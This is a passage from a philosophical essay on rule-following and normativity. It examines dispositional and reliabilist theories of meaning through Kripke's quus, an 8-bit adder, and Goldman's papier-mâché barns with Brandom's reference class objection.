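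Mistakes also happen according to the laws of nature. When a tired bookkeeper carries a 1 instead of a 2, the process in her brain that leads to that step follows the same laws as the processes behind her correct steps. An engineer can use the same principles of electronics to explain why a damaged calculator displays 115 for 68 + 57 and an intact one displays 125. Both displays are regular at this level of description, so irregularity cannot be what makes 115 the wrong answer. If the theorist replies that he meant only regularities in how people use signs, he has chosen some regularities over others and has to say why.

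Laws of nature and norms also differ in what we do when something fails to conform. A real exception shows that a supposed law is not a law, but a norm remains a norm even if people break it every day. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit rotates about 43 arcseconds (0.012 degrees) per century faster than Newton's theory of gravity could explain. Nobody thought that Mercury had made a mistake. Some astronomers searched for an unknown planet that might be disturbing it, and in 1915 Albert Einstein accounted for the difference with a new theory of gravity. When Jones is tired and writes "115", however, we correct Jones and leave arithmetic as it is.

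Kant uses the word "rule" on both sides of this distinction. He remarks in the *Logic* that people speak according to the rules of grammar without being conscious of them, which resembles what he says about fish. But he also denies that logic should take its principles from observing how people think, since its subject is how they ought to think. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he says everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its *conception* of laws.

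Brandom adopts this last idea. People and stones both behave in regular ways, so beings that are subject to norms must differ from other things in having some attitude towards those norms. For a regulist, this attitude would be explicitly thinking of a rule, which would restart the regress of rules. Brandom therefore needs a way of acknowledging a norm that does not consist in thinking about a rule.

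### Scylla and Charybdis

In a passage that Brandom quotes from *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984), John McDowell compares this difficulty to steering between Scylla and Charybdis, the monster and the whirlpool on either side of a strait in the *Odyssey*. Scylla is the idea that understanding is always interpretation, which leads to the regress. We can avoid it by saying that calling something "green" is like crying "Help!" when drowning, simply what one has learnt to do in that situation. But then we risk Charybdis, the picture of a basic level at which people merely react and there are no norms. McDowell asks how a performance can be both a "blind" reaction and a case of going by a rule.

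It is easy to avoid only one of the two problems. A thermostat that turns on the heating below 18 degrees does not need to interpret anything, so no regress arises. But if its switch sticks and the heating stays on all night, this is a fault only because somebody wanted the room at 18 degrees. A tourist who looks up every phrase in a phrase book has the opposite problem. He can speak correctly or incorrectly, but he has to apply the book's entries correctly, and a second book would not help him do that. A satisfactory account of implicit norms has to describe something people can do without consulting a further rule but can still do wrongly.

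Hattiangadi presents the problem as a dilemma between regress and gerrymandering, which is close to McDowell's image but not identical. She argues that an account based on how speakers in fact behave seems to lose the normativity of content, and her first explanation is that many rules fit any finite sequence of behaviour. McDowell's second danger is more general. An account that avoided gerrymandering by selecting a single pattern could still describe a level at which people merely react, so it would answer the selection objection but not the normativity objection.

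McDowell answers that a blind reaction can be a case of following a rule because it belongs to a custom, practice or institution. Brandom wants to go further and explain what a practice must be like for there to be norms in it. In the later paper *How Not to Read Philosophical Investigations*, McDowell objects that Brandom has misread Wittgenstein's remarks on signposts and the paradox in section 201. On McDowell's reading, the correctness that consists in following a rule does not presuppose a more basic kind that doesn't involve following a rule, so a theory of practices has no such kind to explain. He also complains that Brandom makes Wittgenstein's *quietism*, his refusal to construct philosophical theories, look like an excuse for not doing constructive work.

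If McDowell is right, the regress never starts, because it depends on treating a thought as something that just "stands there" until somebody interprets it. Hattiangadi replies that this does not help with Brandom's version of the regress. Brandom assumes only that expressions and thoughts have content because there are standards for applying them correctly. On her view, the regress then arises because thinkers have to follow those standards, and they must understand a rule before they can follow it.

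Appealing to practices may not avoid the regress either. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Practices*, McCullagh (2002) argues against readers who think Wittgenstein proves that taking part in a practice is more basic than following a rule. He says that if there is an explanatory regress of rules, there is also one of practices. Such a regress might arise because people can take part in a practice well or badly, just as they can apply a rule well or badly. McCullagh suggests that Wittgenstein mentions practices to draw attention to aspects of rule-following that we tend to neglect, and this doesn't require claiming that practices explain rules. Brandom does claim that, so he has to say what it is to take part in a practice correctly without appealing to a further practice or to a regularity in what its members do.

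## Dispositions as the source of a unique pattern

The pupil's teacher never said beforehand that 1002 comes after 1000, but he would have said so if anyone had asked. According to the dispositional theory of meaning, truths of this kind pick out one pattern where past behaviour leaves many open. A disposition is what someone or something would do in given circumstances, whether or not the circumstances arise. A wine glass in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if somebody dropped it. In its simplest form, the theory is:

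A performance p in circumstances c is correct if and only if p is what the speaker is disposed to do in c.

Dispositions narrow down the patterns much further than past behaviour does. When the clerk had sorted ten of his sixteen cards, his behaviour fitted 64 patterns. If there is an answer he would give for each of the other six cards, only one of the 64 fits all his dispositions, and nobody has to argue that it is the simplest or most natural. The theory also rules out Kripke's original quus, since Jones was disposed to answer "125" to "68 + 57" before anyone asked him.

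Dispositionalists differ over how closely meaning and dispositions are connected. In *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, Boghossian (2015) distinguishes several versions of dispositionalism. The strongest is that "Jones means addition by '+'" is synonymous with some statement about his dispositions. A weaker version is that meaning addition *is* having a certain disposition, as water is H₂O, even if the two phrases are not synonymous. The weakest is that two speakers cannot differ in what they mean without differing in some disposition. Boghossian thinks that Kripke mostly had definitions in mind, but that some of his objections can be extended to even the weakest version.

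### Numbers too large to add

Kripke's first objection is that a person's dispositions are finite. Addition assigns a sum to every pair of numbers, and most numbers are too large for anyone to grasp. If Jones wrote one digit per second for eighty years without sleeping, he would write about 2.5 billion digits. Asked to add 57 to a number with three billion digits, he would die before he finished copying it, so he is not disposed to answer with the sum.

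Boghossian calls such numbers *inaccessible*. A more compact notation, such as exponents, makes more numbers accessible, but there is still a largest one that Jones could compute with, and he would have to learn the notation from words that already had meanings. A function that agrees with addition for all accessible numbers but gives 5 if either number is inaccessible fits Jones's dispositions exactly as well as addition does.

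The British philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions are also infinite in a sense. A glass is disposed to break at infinitely many places, including planets around Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian answered that the glass could have the same physical structure on Alpha Centauri as it has here, whereas Jones would need a very different brain, perhaps one the size of the universe, to add inaccessible numbers. With such a brain he would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody concludes from this that Jones has the ability to be world champion.

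It is less clear how much damage the objection does. It doesn't change which answers are correct for any sum that anyone will ever attempt, so "5" is still a wrong answer to "68 + 57". But it does affect general statements. "The sum of two positive numbers is greater than either of them" is true of addition but false of the function that gives 5 for inaccessible numbers. If nothing settles which function Jones means, it is also unsettled whether this sentence is true as he uses it. That is a serious result for the philosophy of mathematics, though someone who only wants to distinguish correct answers from mistakes in the sums that people actually do could accept it.

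In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom sets the finitude objection aside as controversial. He instead argues against dispositional accounts on the ground that nobody can violate their own dispositions.

### Dispositions to make mistakes

This claim is close to Kripke's second objection. Suppose Smith regularly forgets to carry. Asked for 19 + 19, he drops the 1 and answers "28". We want to say that he means addition and has made a mistake. On the simple dispositional theory, however, "28" is correct because he is disposed to say it, and by "+" he means addition without carrying. Lane, in *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox*, describes a less orderly speaker, Gertrude, who answers some sums with a number one too high, rolls her eyes at others because simple arithmetic bores her, and sneezes whenever she hears "57". If all these dispositions count, she means no function that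 anybody would recognise.

Brandom argues more generally that whatever a person does, he was disposed to do in exactly those circumstances, so if the standard is what he is disposed to do, he always meets it. This is true if "those circumstances" cover everything about the occasion, including the late hour and the state of his nerves. But people usually ascribe dispositions without specifying the circumstances so fully. A fragile glass packed in wool is still fragile even if it survives a fall. Likewise, Jones can be disposed to answer "125" and still write "115" at midnight, so in this ordinary sense people can act against their dispositions.

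The dispositionalist then has to explain why the standard is what Jones would write when he is rested, since he is just as truly disposed to write "115" when he is tired. *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* (Berg, 2025) presents the problem as the need to privilege one set of dispositions over others for a reason that is neither circular nor ad hoc. Brandom's claim therefore does not refute the theory on its own, but it returns the theorist to the position he was in with regularities, where he had several candidates and needed a reason to choose one.

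Kripke's third objection would remain even if a reason were found. Kripke writes that the relation between what Jones means and what he does next is "normative, not descriptive". If Jones meant addition and intends to keep to that meaning, it follows that he *should* answer "125", not that he will. A disposition only concerns what he will or would do.

Boghossian doubts that this objection works, partly because philosophers dispute whether meaning involves any "ought". But even if the *concept* of meaning is normative and the concept of a disposition is not, meaning might still consist in a disposition. Similarly, a utilitarian can hold that an act's goodness consists in its producing the greatest happiness, while admitting that "good" does not mean "productive of happiness". Boghossian argues instead that Jones is disposed to say "125" when he looks at "68 + 57" because he means addition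 by "+". Nothing can explain itself, so meaning addition cannot be that disposition. A dispositionalist can reply that a general disposition explains the particular one. Jones is disposed to say "125" now because he is disposed to give sums in general, just as this glass would break on this floor because it is fragile. Boghossian would have to show that meaning addition also explains the general disposition, which the dispositionalist denies.

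### An adder that returns 44 for 200 + 100

The difficulty about error is easier to see in a machine, whose dispositions are few enough for engineers to list. An 8-bit adder is a circuit that takes two eight-digit binary numbers, each from 0 to 255, and returns a third. The sum of 200 (11001000) and 100 (01100100) is 300 (100101100), which has nine binary digits. The output has room for only eight, so the adder drops the leading 1, worth 256, and returns 00101100, which is 44.

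Whether the circuit is a faulty adder depends on what it is supposed to compute. It has 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. For 32,896 of them it returns the sum, and for the other 32,640 it returns 256 less than the sum. The circuit is wrong on almost half its inputs if it is supposed to do ordinary addition, but it is never wrong if it is supposed to do addition modulo 256, in which 0 follows 255 as 1 o'clock follows 12. Both verdicts are consistent with the complete list of what the circuit would do. The list determines a single function, addition modulo 256, only if we assume that none of the outputs is an error.

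The assumption matters because the circuit can break. If a wire breaks so that the output digit worth 4 is always 0, the circuit will return 40 for 200 + 100. Its owner will say it is broken, although it computes its new function as dependably as it computed the old one. To call this a malfunction, the owner needs a standard that the new outputs fail to meet, and he cannot get that standard from the circuit's current dispositions.

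Kripke makes this point about machines in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Gears can slip and wires can melt, and whether that counts as a malfunction depends on what the designer intended. A designer with unusual purposes might have wanted the wires to melt, so the same machine could be broken for one person and work perfectly for another. Appealing to the designer's intentions doesn't help explain what people mean, because those intentions have content too, and the sceptic will ask what gives them that content.

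Whether the adder is right can also depend on what its digits stand for. Most computers represent negative numbers by a convention called two's complement, in which an eight-digit string that would ordinarily stand for a number of 128 or more stands for that number minus 256.

| | First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits | 11001000 | 01100100 | 00101100 |
| Ordinary reading | 200 | 100 | 44 |
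| Two's complement | −56 | 100 | 44 |

In two's complement, the circuit has added −56 and 100 and returned exactly the right answer. Nothing inside it differs between the two readings.

### Other things being equal

An obvious way to exclude mistakes is to idealise. On this view, Jones means addition if he would answer with the sum *other things being equal*, that is, when he is sober and attentive, lives long enough and has enough memory. This would deal with numbers too large for him to add as well as with the mistaken answer "115".

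Kripke asks how anyone knows what Jones would say with a vastly enlarged brain. If the extra brain matter lets Jones carry out his intention, he will give sums if he means addition and the values of quaddition if he means quaddition. The claim about the idealised Jones is therefore true because of what he means, so it cannot explain that meaning.

Jerry Fodor defended such clauses on the grounds that the sciences use them all the time, but the sciences usually spell them out in more detail. Boyle's law, according to which a gas at constant temperature has half the volume at twice the pressure, holds exactly only for a gas whose molecules take up no room and do not attract one another. A physicist can state those conditions without mentioning the law, then derive the law from them. A dispositionalist would need to state conditions without mentioning sums, then derive from them that Jones would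 give sums.

Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, argued that nobody can state ideal conditions for meaning in general without assuming what they are meant to explain. On a dark night a speaker may call a horse a "cow", so the ideal conditions must include good light and a short distance. But what people say about what they see also depends on what they believe. A speaker with a mistaken idea of what cows look like may call a horse a "cow" even in good light and at a short distance, so the theorist has to add that the speaker has no misleading beliefs. Endlessly many beliefs might mislead someone, and they have nothing in common except that they lead to wrong answers, given what "cow" means. Besides, saying what a speaker believes already ascribes content to his thoughts.

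This argument is better than Kripke's because it explains why a longer list of conditions would not be enough. A theorist may mention beliefs if he takes thoughts for granted and wants to explain only the meanings of words. But he then needs another account of how a thought can be about cows rather than about cows and some horses, and an account based on dispositions will face the same problem.

### Competence and performance

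Linguists have idealised speakers for decades. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the American linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's *competence*, which is her knowledge of the language, from her *performance*, which also depends on memory, attention and chance. "The mouse the cat caught escaped" is an ordinary English sentence. Most people get lost in "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped", although it just adds another clause in the same way. A linguist can therefore count it as grammatical and attribute the difficulty to memory. The proposal is that Jones is likewise competent in addition, and that fatigue and death affect only his performance.

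Kripke objected in a footnote that competence, understood this way, depends on the idea of following a rule and therefore cannot explain it. Chomsky replied in *Knowledge of Language* (1986) that a theory of competence describes a state of the speaker's mind, and that linguists use evidence to choose between such theories, as other scientists do.

Chomsky is right that the distinction between competence and performance has empirical content. If Jones gets long sums wrong in his head but does better with paper and more time, the trouble was memory. If he makes the same mistakes, it was probably something else. Experiments like this can separate some errors from what a person knows, without the experimenter simply deciding which answers count. But they can't test sums of numbers too large for anyone to add. They also don't settle whether Smith, who forgets to carry even on paper, is bad at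 addition or is competently following a different rule, addition without carrying.

The adder has the same ambiguity. It is a chain of eight identical units, each of which adds one column of digits and passes any carry to the next. One engineer may describe it as a device for ordinary addition that has too few units, and another as a complete device for addition modulo 256. The circuit diagram fits both descriptions, which differ over where the adder's competence ends and the limits on its performance begin.

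### Warren's defence

In *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020), Jared Warren tries to answer both the finitude objection and the error objection without invoking idealised brains. ("Kripkenstein" is a common nickname for Wittgenstein as Kripke reads him.) For large numbers, he appeals to *composite* dispositions, which are built from a person's dispositions to perform single steps.

In column addition, for example, Jones has two digits to add in each column, and perhaps a carried 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. He will never reach the trillionth column of a sum, but he could add it if somebody showed it to him, because it would look like one of the 200. Putting the steps together gives an answer for numbers of any length, so we don't have to imagine a larger or longer-lived Jones.

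This is a better reply than the comparison with fragile glass, but it leaves open how to combine the steps. A sceptic could combine them in the usual way up to the trillionth column and write 0 in every column after that. Jones's dispositions to perform single steps are the same under both combinations, and he has no disposition to do anything after a trillion columns. It would be perverse to prefer the sceptic's combination because it is more complicated, but its complexity is not a fact about what Jones is disposed to do.

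Warren's answer about error relies on three conditions, which Berg sets out in turn:

- A situation is *normal* if nothing outside or inside the speaker is interfering with his general cognitive functioning.
- A disposition is *general* if the speaker acts accordingly in the overwhelming majority of situations of the relevant kind.
- An answer is *stable* if the proportion of other answers approaches zero as the speaker makes more and more independent attempts.

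On Warren's view, Jones means addition if he has a general and stable disposition to answer with the sum in normal situations, where nothing interferes. To settle what counts as interference, Warren appeals to the circumstances in which human cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed, so a mind-altering gas counts but oxygen doesn't. He admits that some errors will occur even in normal situations, and so avoids Boghossian's charge, which concerned conditions that exclude every error. An occasional "115" at noon is a mistake because it differs from the answer Jones nearly always gives.

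The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that Jones could have this disposition and still mean some other function, in which case his sums would be mistakes. It argues that Warren could exclude this only by adding that Jones means addition. The objection is weaker than it looks, because Warren proposes that meaning addition consists in having the disposition, which would make this case impossible. One cannot refute the claim that water is H₂O by saying that a glass of H₂O might contain something other than water. A critic needs to describe someone who has the disposition but whom people would judge, before hearing the theory, not to mean addition.

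Berg adapts a case from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. A speaker cannot tell elms from beeches, and in broad daylight he consistently calls both "elms". Warren's conditions imply that he means *elm or beech* by "elm". But he knows that elms and beeches are different trees and that "elm" names only one of them, so he seems to be misusing the word by his own standard. If the dispositionalist adds that the speaker is also disposed to accept correction from people who know trees, Berg replies that the standard now lies outside the speaker, and that what makes those people's usage correct still has to be explained.

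The case shows that Warren can't count a response as a mistake if a rested, attentive speaker gives it almost every time. It does not affect his treatment of occasional slips, and it would not be a problem for a dispositionalist who gave up correctness altogether. *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* accepts the sceptic's conclusion that no criteria of correctness govern the use of words, and proposes to think of meaning in terms of agreement between speakers' dispositions or, for an isolated speaker, the stability of that speaker's dispositions. That may be enough to explain how people communicate, but a regularity theorist who wants to explain why the pupil's 1004 is a mistake would need a different account.

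### What counts as the same sign

Berg has another counterexample, in which Jones answers "68 + 57" again and again. *Temporal quaddition* is the rule of quadding on every prime-numbered attempt and adding on all the others. Jones always says "125", so he departs from this rule on attempts 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. But primes become rarer. They make up 25 of the first 100 numbers and about 8 per cent of the first million, and the proportion approaches zero. So Jones's answers conform to temporal quaddition in the overwhelming majority of cases, and his disposition to conform to it is stable.

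Warren replies that his theory assigns one answer to each question, and the stable answer to "68 + 57" is "125". Temporal quaddition requires two different answers to that question, so it is not a candidate. But this reply assumes that Jones faces the same question on the seventh attempt as on the sixth. If the number of the attempt can be part of the question, he faces a new question each time, just as the clerk's card 0110 might be a new case on Tuesday.

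Lane argues that every dispositional theory makes an assumption of this kind. A disposition to answer "68 + 57" with "125" connects a type of stimulus with a type of response, and the theorist takes for granted what belongs to each type. But no two utterances of "plus" sound exactly alike. "COO-pon" and "KYOO-pon" are pronunciations of the same word, while "PRO-duce" and "pro-DUCE" are different words. Wittgenstein noticed that the problem of continuing a series arises even for 2, 2, 2, 2, because one can ask how the pupil knows what counts as writing "the same figure" after the five-hundredth 2.

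To show that the assumption matters, Lane imagines Martian scientists whose plus sign includes our "+" and many different noises that seem unrelated to us. The Martians find that English speakers respond to this sign with the sum, and they conclude that we mean addition by it. They are wrong, because we do not regard all those noises as one sign. So a speaker's responses are evidence of what she means by a sign only if she already groups its occurrences together. According to Lane, that grouping is itself a case of following a rule, so the dispositionalist has assumed what he set out to explain.

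The dispositionalist can reply that grouping does not always require a rule. In one common family of circuits, an input below 0.8 volts counts as 0 and an input above 2 volts counts as 1. The transistors respond in one way to the low voltages and in another to the high ones, without having to recognise anything. If a speaker's ears and brain sort sounds in a similar way, causal facts determine which sounds are occurrences of "plus", and the Martian sign is excluded because nothing in us responds to it as a unit.

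Lane answers that a rule-follower acts self-consciously. A pupil who intends to write "O" but writes "CHÈVRE" has made a mistake, whereas a fragile vase that fails to break has not. This is true, but it repeats the normativity objection and leaves open whether causes could determine which sounds count as the same.

A remark by the philosopher Donald Davidson, which Lane quotes as an epigraph, raises a harder problem for the causal reply. If two sounds count as the same because a speaker reacts to them alike, one can ask "what makes these reactions relevantly similar to each other?", because any two reactions are alike in some respects and different in others. The circuit's engineers chose which respect matters when they set the thresholds. For a brain, a scientist would presumably choose the similarities that best explain how people behave, and ignore gerrymandered ones like those between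 the Martian noises. That policy is sensible, but it relies on a ranking of similarities that does not come from the speaker's dispositions.

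## Reliability and the choice of reference class

One way to rank similarities is by which differences in the world a speaker reliably responds to. A thermostat, for example, consistently responds one way to a cold room and another way to a warm one. Brandom calls a stable tendency of this kind a *reliable differential response*. On this proposal, a speaker's word "barn" applies to barns because barns are what reliably prompt him to say it.

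Reliability is more forgiving than the simplest dispositional theory, since a reliable speaker can still get things wrong now and then. Warren already relied on this when he required a disposition to hold in the overwhelming majority of situations. But a majority is always a majority *of* something. Let R be a *reference class*, the set of cases over which we measure reliability. A speaker's reliability with respect to a pattern f is then

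r(f, R) = (number of cases c in R where the speaker does f(c)) ÷ (number of cases in R).

According to the proposal, the standard for a word is the pattern that the speaker conforms to reliably enough. This definition mentions the pattern, f, but omits the reference class, R, over which reliability is measured.

### Henry and the papier-mâché barns

The standard example comes from the theory of knowledge. Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, describes Henry, who is driving through the countryside and naming things for his son, such as a cow, a tractor, a silo and a barn. Henry has excellent eyesight and plenty of time to look, and he identifies the barn correctly. Most people would say that he knows it is a barn.

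Then we learn that the district is full of papier-mâché facades, which look exactly like barns from the road but have no back walls or interiors. Henry has just arrived and hasn't passed any of them. Still, he would have taken any of them for a barn, and most people now hesitate to say that he knows. Yet his belief is still true, he has the same evidence for it, and a real barn caused it.

Goldman explains that knowing something requires being able to tell it apart from the relevant alternatives. The object could always have been a facade, but the facades in the district make that possibility relevant. Goldman then asks whether it would be relevant if the only facades were in Sweden, or if Sweden had once had a single facade and now had none. He is attracted to the view that Henry's circumstances do not determine a unique set of relevant alternatives, though he remains officially neutral.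 Brandom later turned Goldman's question into an objection.

### Widening the region

Brandom uses the example in chapter 4 of *Making It Explicit* and chapter 3 of *Articulating Reasons* (2000). In his version, the county contains one real barn, which the driver happens to be looking at, and 999 facades. The other counties in the state have only real barns. Facades outnumber real barns in the country as a whole, but real barns are more common worldwide.

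The county's figures in the table are Brandom's, and the others are invented. The state adds 10,000 real barns to the county's one real barn, the country adds 200,000 facades, and the world adds 5 million real barns. Suppose Henry looks once at each structure from the road and says "barn" every time.

| Region | Barns | Facades | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| County | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| State | 10,001 | 999 | 90.9% |
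| Country | 10,001 | 200,999 | 4.7% |
| World | 5,010,001 | 200,999 | 96.1% |

Henry is the same in every row, with the same eyes, brain and dispositions, and he is looking at the same barn. Brandom accepts that Henry has a definite and objective reliability relative to each region, but denies that the facts determine which region to use. Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, quotes Brandom's conclusion that "nothing in the way the world is privileges one of those reference classes".

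The regions need not be nested or follow existing borders. Within the state, a boundary that winds around the facades to enclose only barns makes Henry 100 per cent reliable, while one that encloses only facades makes him 0 per cent reliable. County lines have no more to do with Henry's eyesight than these boundaries do, so the objection that these boundaries are artificial would apply to county lines too.

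### The probability of a single case

Brandom's argument is an instance of an old problem about probability. The English logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that any individual belongs to indefinitely many classes, which may have different statistics. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This advice doesn't help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other.

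Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss such a case. Only 10 of the 1,000 spectators at a rodeo paid to get in. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99 per cent if we class him as a spectator, 10 per cent if we class him as a Scout and 33 per cent if we class him as a Canadian. (Taken literally, these figures settle the matter by accident. Nine Scouts and two Canadians would make eleven people who paid, unless somebody was both, so Alfred must have paid. If eleven people had paid, the puzzle would remain.)

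The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every major interpretation of probability faces some version of the reference class problem. He suggested that the basic notion is conditional probability, the probability of one thing *given* another. On this view, Henry's reliability can be stated only relative to a reference class, just as his driving speed can be stated only relative to some other object.

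Zalabardo thinks we can answer Brandom's challenge without drawing a boundary at all. A facade is bad for Henry's knowledge because he risks standing in front of it and taking it for a barn, and this risk is greater for some facades than for others. If we assume for simplicity that the risk falls with distance, every facade in the galaxy counts, but the remote ones count for almost nothing.

Zalabardo applies this weighting to how likely Henry would be to believe in a barn if there were none, but the table's figures can illustrate the idea. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the next barn-like structure Henry sees is in the county, a 9 per cent chance that it is elsewhere in the state, a 0.9 per cent chance that it is elsewhere in the country and a 0.1 per cent chance that it is abroad. His chance of being right is then

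0.9 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.009 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.0919,

or about 9.2 per cent. If every barn abroad were a facade, it would be 9.1 per cent. Henry therefore doesn't know that he is looking at a barn, and nobody has to count the barns in Sweden to find this out.

This is a good answer to the part of Brandom's argument that concerns distant regions. But the weights are probabilities too, so they also depend on a choice of reference class. Suppose Henry sells farm machinery. He is spending today in the county, but over the year 90 per cent of the structures he passes are elsewhere in the state and 10 per cent are here. If we take the weights from his driving over the year, his chance of being right is 90 per cent. We could also take them from his driving today, since both descriptions of his driving are true.

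In reply to a related worry, Zalabardo says that the laws of nature determine the probabilities. He also measures how well a belief tracks the truth by a ratio: how likely the subject is to hold it if it is true, divided by how likely he is to hold it if it is false. Possibilities in which Henry is absent don't affect this ratio, because if there is only one chance in a thousand that he is on the road at all, both figures shrink a thousandfold. But the weighting by distance also requires that Henry be more likely to be in this county than in Sweden, and it is harder to see how the laws of nature alone could make that so.

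### From knowing to meaning

So far the question has been whether Henry *knows* that he is looking at a barn. The regularity theorist instead needs reliability to explain what makes "barn" the wrong word for a facade.

Henry doesn't change what he means by "barn" when he drives into another county. Goldman's story depends on this, since Henry can *mistake* a facade for a barn only if his word already applies to barns and not to facades. We may be able to accept that Henry's knowledge varies with the region, but it would be absurd for his meaning to vary that way. A reliability theory of meaning therefore needs a fixed reference class even more than a reliability theory of knowledge does.

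Even fixing the reference class would not solve the problem. In every case in the table, Henry's responses fit the pattern of saying "barn" to anything that looks like a barn from the road, so this pattern is 100 per cent reliable in the county, the state, the country and the world. If the most reliable pattern sets the standard, Henry is right to call a facade a barn. If a pattern only has to pass a threshold of, say, 90 per cent, this one passes in all four regions, and the pattern of saying "barn" only to barns also passes in the state and the world. Brandom's nested regions show that the correct pattern sometimes fails the test, but it is a greater difficulty that the incorrect pattern passes in every region.

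A theorist might choose the region where Henry learnt the word, as Fred Dretske proposed in his theory of mental content. Suppose Henry grew up among real barns, before anybody built a facade. Within that class of cases he was perfectly reliable about barns, but also about things that look like barns from the road. The two patterns match in every case in the class, so this choice brings back the original gerrymandering problem.

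A better reply is that the table includes only glances from a car. If Henry stopped and walked behind a facade, he would say that it wasn't a barn, and that response fits the pattern for barns, not the pattern for things that look like barns. The reliabilist is right to include such cases, but people glance far more often than they inspect. If Henry glances at 990 facades and walks behind 10, the pattern for looks fits his responses 990 times and the pattern for barns 10 times. The reliabilist wants the ten inspections to count for more, presumably because walking behind a building is a better way to find out whether it is a barn. But that reason assumes that Henry is trying to identify barns. Boghossian made the same objection to appeals to ideal conditions.

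Scale doesn't help here either, although it does help with prediction. Roth and Tolbert show that two statistical models which often disagree cannot both remain equally good for long, because the cases where they disagree form a reference class of their own. If one model gives people in that class a 90 per cent chance of returning to hospital and the other gives them 10 per cent, researchers can count how many return, and at least one model will need correcting. This removes widespread disagreement but leaves the problem about a single individual. The method works because researchers can check the models against a further fact, whether people return to hospital. The patterns for barns and for things that look like barns differ over facades. Observing Henry in front of more facades would show what he says, but not whether he is right to say it, which is what the theorist is trying to explain.

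### Which process is reliable?

Brandom keeps Henry's way of forming beliefs fixed and varies the surroundings. Conee and Feldman (1998) do the reverse in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. They target *process reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. They are willing to assess reliability over the situations people typically encounter, and they ask which process to assess.

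In their example, Smith looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree nearby. Only a *type* of process has a success rate, and what happens in Smith's eyes and brain is a single event. That event belongs to many types, including forming a belief by sight, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and classifying a tree that is behind a solid obstruction. The last is usually unreliable, but here the obstruction is a pane of glass. Reliabilism has no consequences for Smith's belief until the reliabilist says which type matters.

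Bishop argues that every plausible theory of justification faces some version of this problem. *The specificity of the generality problem* (Conee 2013) replies by describing a version specific to process reliabilism. A theorist of meaning gains little whichever of them is right, since sharing a problem with one's rivals doesn't solve it. The solutions reliabilists have offered are more useful to examine, because some might work for meaning even if they fail for knowledge.

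The American philosopher William Alston treated belief formation as a psychological function that takes features of experience as inputs and gives beliefs as outputs. He acknowledged that any input-output pair belongs to many mathematical functions, but held that only one of them is psychologically real. Conee and Feldman reply that many of them are psychologically real. When Smith responds to a leaf, she exercises a disposition to judge that exact shape to be a maple's, a broader disposition to judge similar shapes to be maples', and a still broader one to sort trees by their leaves. They compare this to a pot of water boiling at sea level, which is equally an instance of water boiling and of liquid boiling.

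Alston begins from the fact that one performance fits many functions and claims that psychology selects one. If he were right, his proposal would be exactly what a regularity theorist needs. Psychology can exclude some candidates. If an experimenter covers the leaves and Smith can no longer identify the tree, the experimenter has learnt something about which function is at work. But the same kind of experiment would show that Henry responds to the fronts of buildings, and that finding would not make his responses to facades mistakes.

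Alston also suggested making the type as specific as possible, so that it includes only processes with all the same causal features. This gives a unique type, but Conee and Feldman show that it makes some silly beliefs reliable. In their example, Jones thinks that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six because that is his "tree number", gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm. If only elms have leaves with exactly those notches, his method never fails when it starts from such a leaf, and it counts as no less reliable than an expert's. The proposal has a more basic defect for a theory of meaning, which needs a pattern that covers different cases, because a type that includes only cases exactly like this one has no implications for them.

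Mark Heller appealed to context to identify the relevant type of process. People call things "reliable" without specifying a type, and they usually understand each other. Conee and Feldman grant that this can work. If Jones lists three ways to start his old car, uses one of them and says "That process is reliable", everybody knows which type he means. But most conversations about what people know contain no such list. The speaker may also have the wrong process in mind. For example, Jones may think that Smith identified a bird from a brief glimpse in bad light, when she actually recognised its song.

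Context might still be a reasonable answer for knowledge. Goldman's preferred view allows the relevant alternatives to depend partly on who is talking about Henry. But someone who hopes to explain meaning by reliability can't use this answer. What a speaker has in mind is already a thought about one kind of thing and not another, so it presupposes the sort of fact the theory has to explain. Besides, if the people who describe Henry choose the class, the standard for his word comes from them and not from his regular behaviour. Brandom would welcome this result, because he thinks calling someone reliable is itself a way of endorsing what they say.

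Juan Comesaña, an epistemologist, proposed in 2006 that the relevant type is *producing a belief that p on the basis of evidence e*. Every theory of justification has to distinguish between having evidence and basing a belief on it, so the reliabilist needs no extra assumption to use this type. The proposal may well be the best of these answers for knowledge, but it can't help explain meaning, because one can't identify the type without already knowing that the belief is the belief that p.

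### Which link in the chain?

Even if somebody solved all these problems and no one had ever built a facade, reliability would still not determine what Henry's word is about. When he sees a barn, sunlight reflects off its boards and forms an image on his retina, signals travel along the optic nerve, and after further activity in the brain he says "barn". His saying it depends on every link in this chain, so if the barn reliably prompts the word, the light and the image do too. He might therefore be responding to barns, to patterns of light or to patterns of stimulation in his own eye. The chain also extends back to the carpenters who built the barn and the farmer who paid them.

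What a thermostat detects is just as indeterminate. It turns on the heating when the room is cold, but also when a metal strip inside the thermostat is cold, and when the strip bends far enough to close a switch. If the afternoon sun warms the strip while the room stays at 16 degrees, the heating stays off, which is an error only if the thermostat is supposed to detect cold rooms rather than cold strips.

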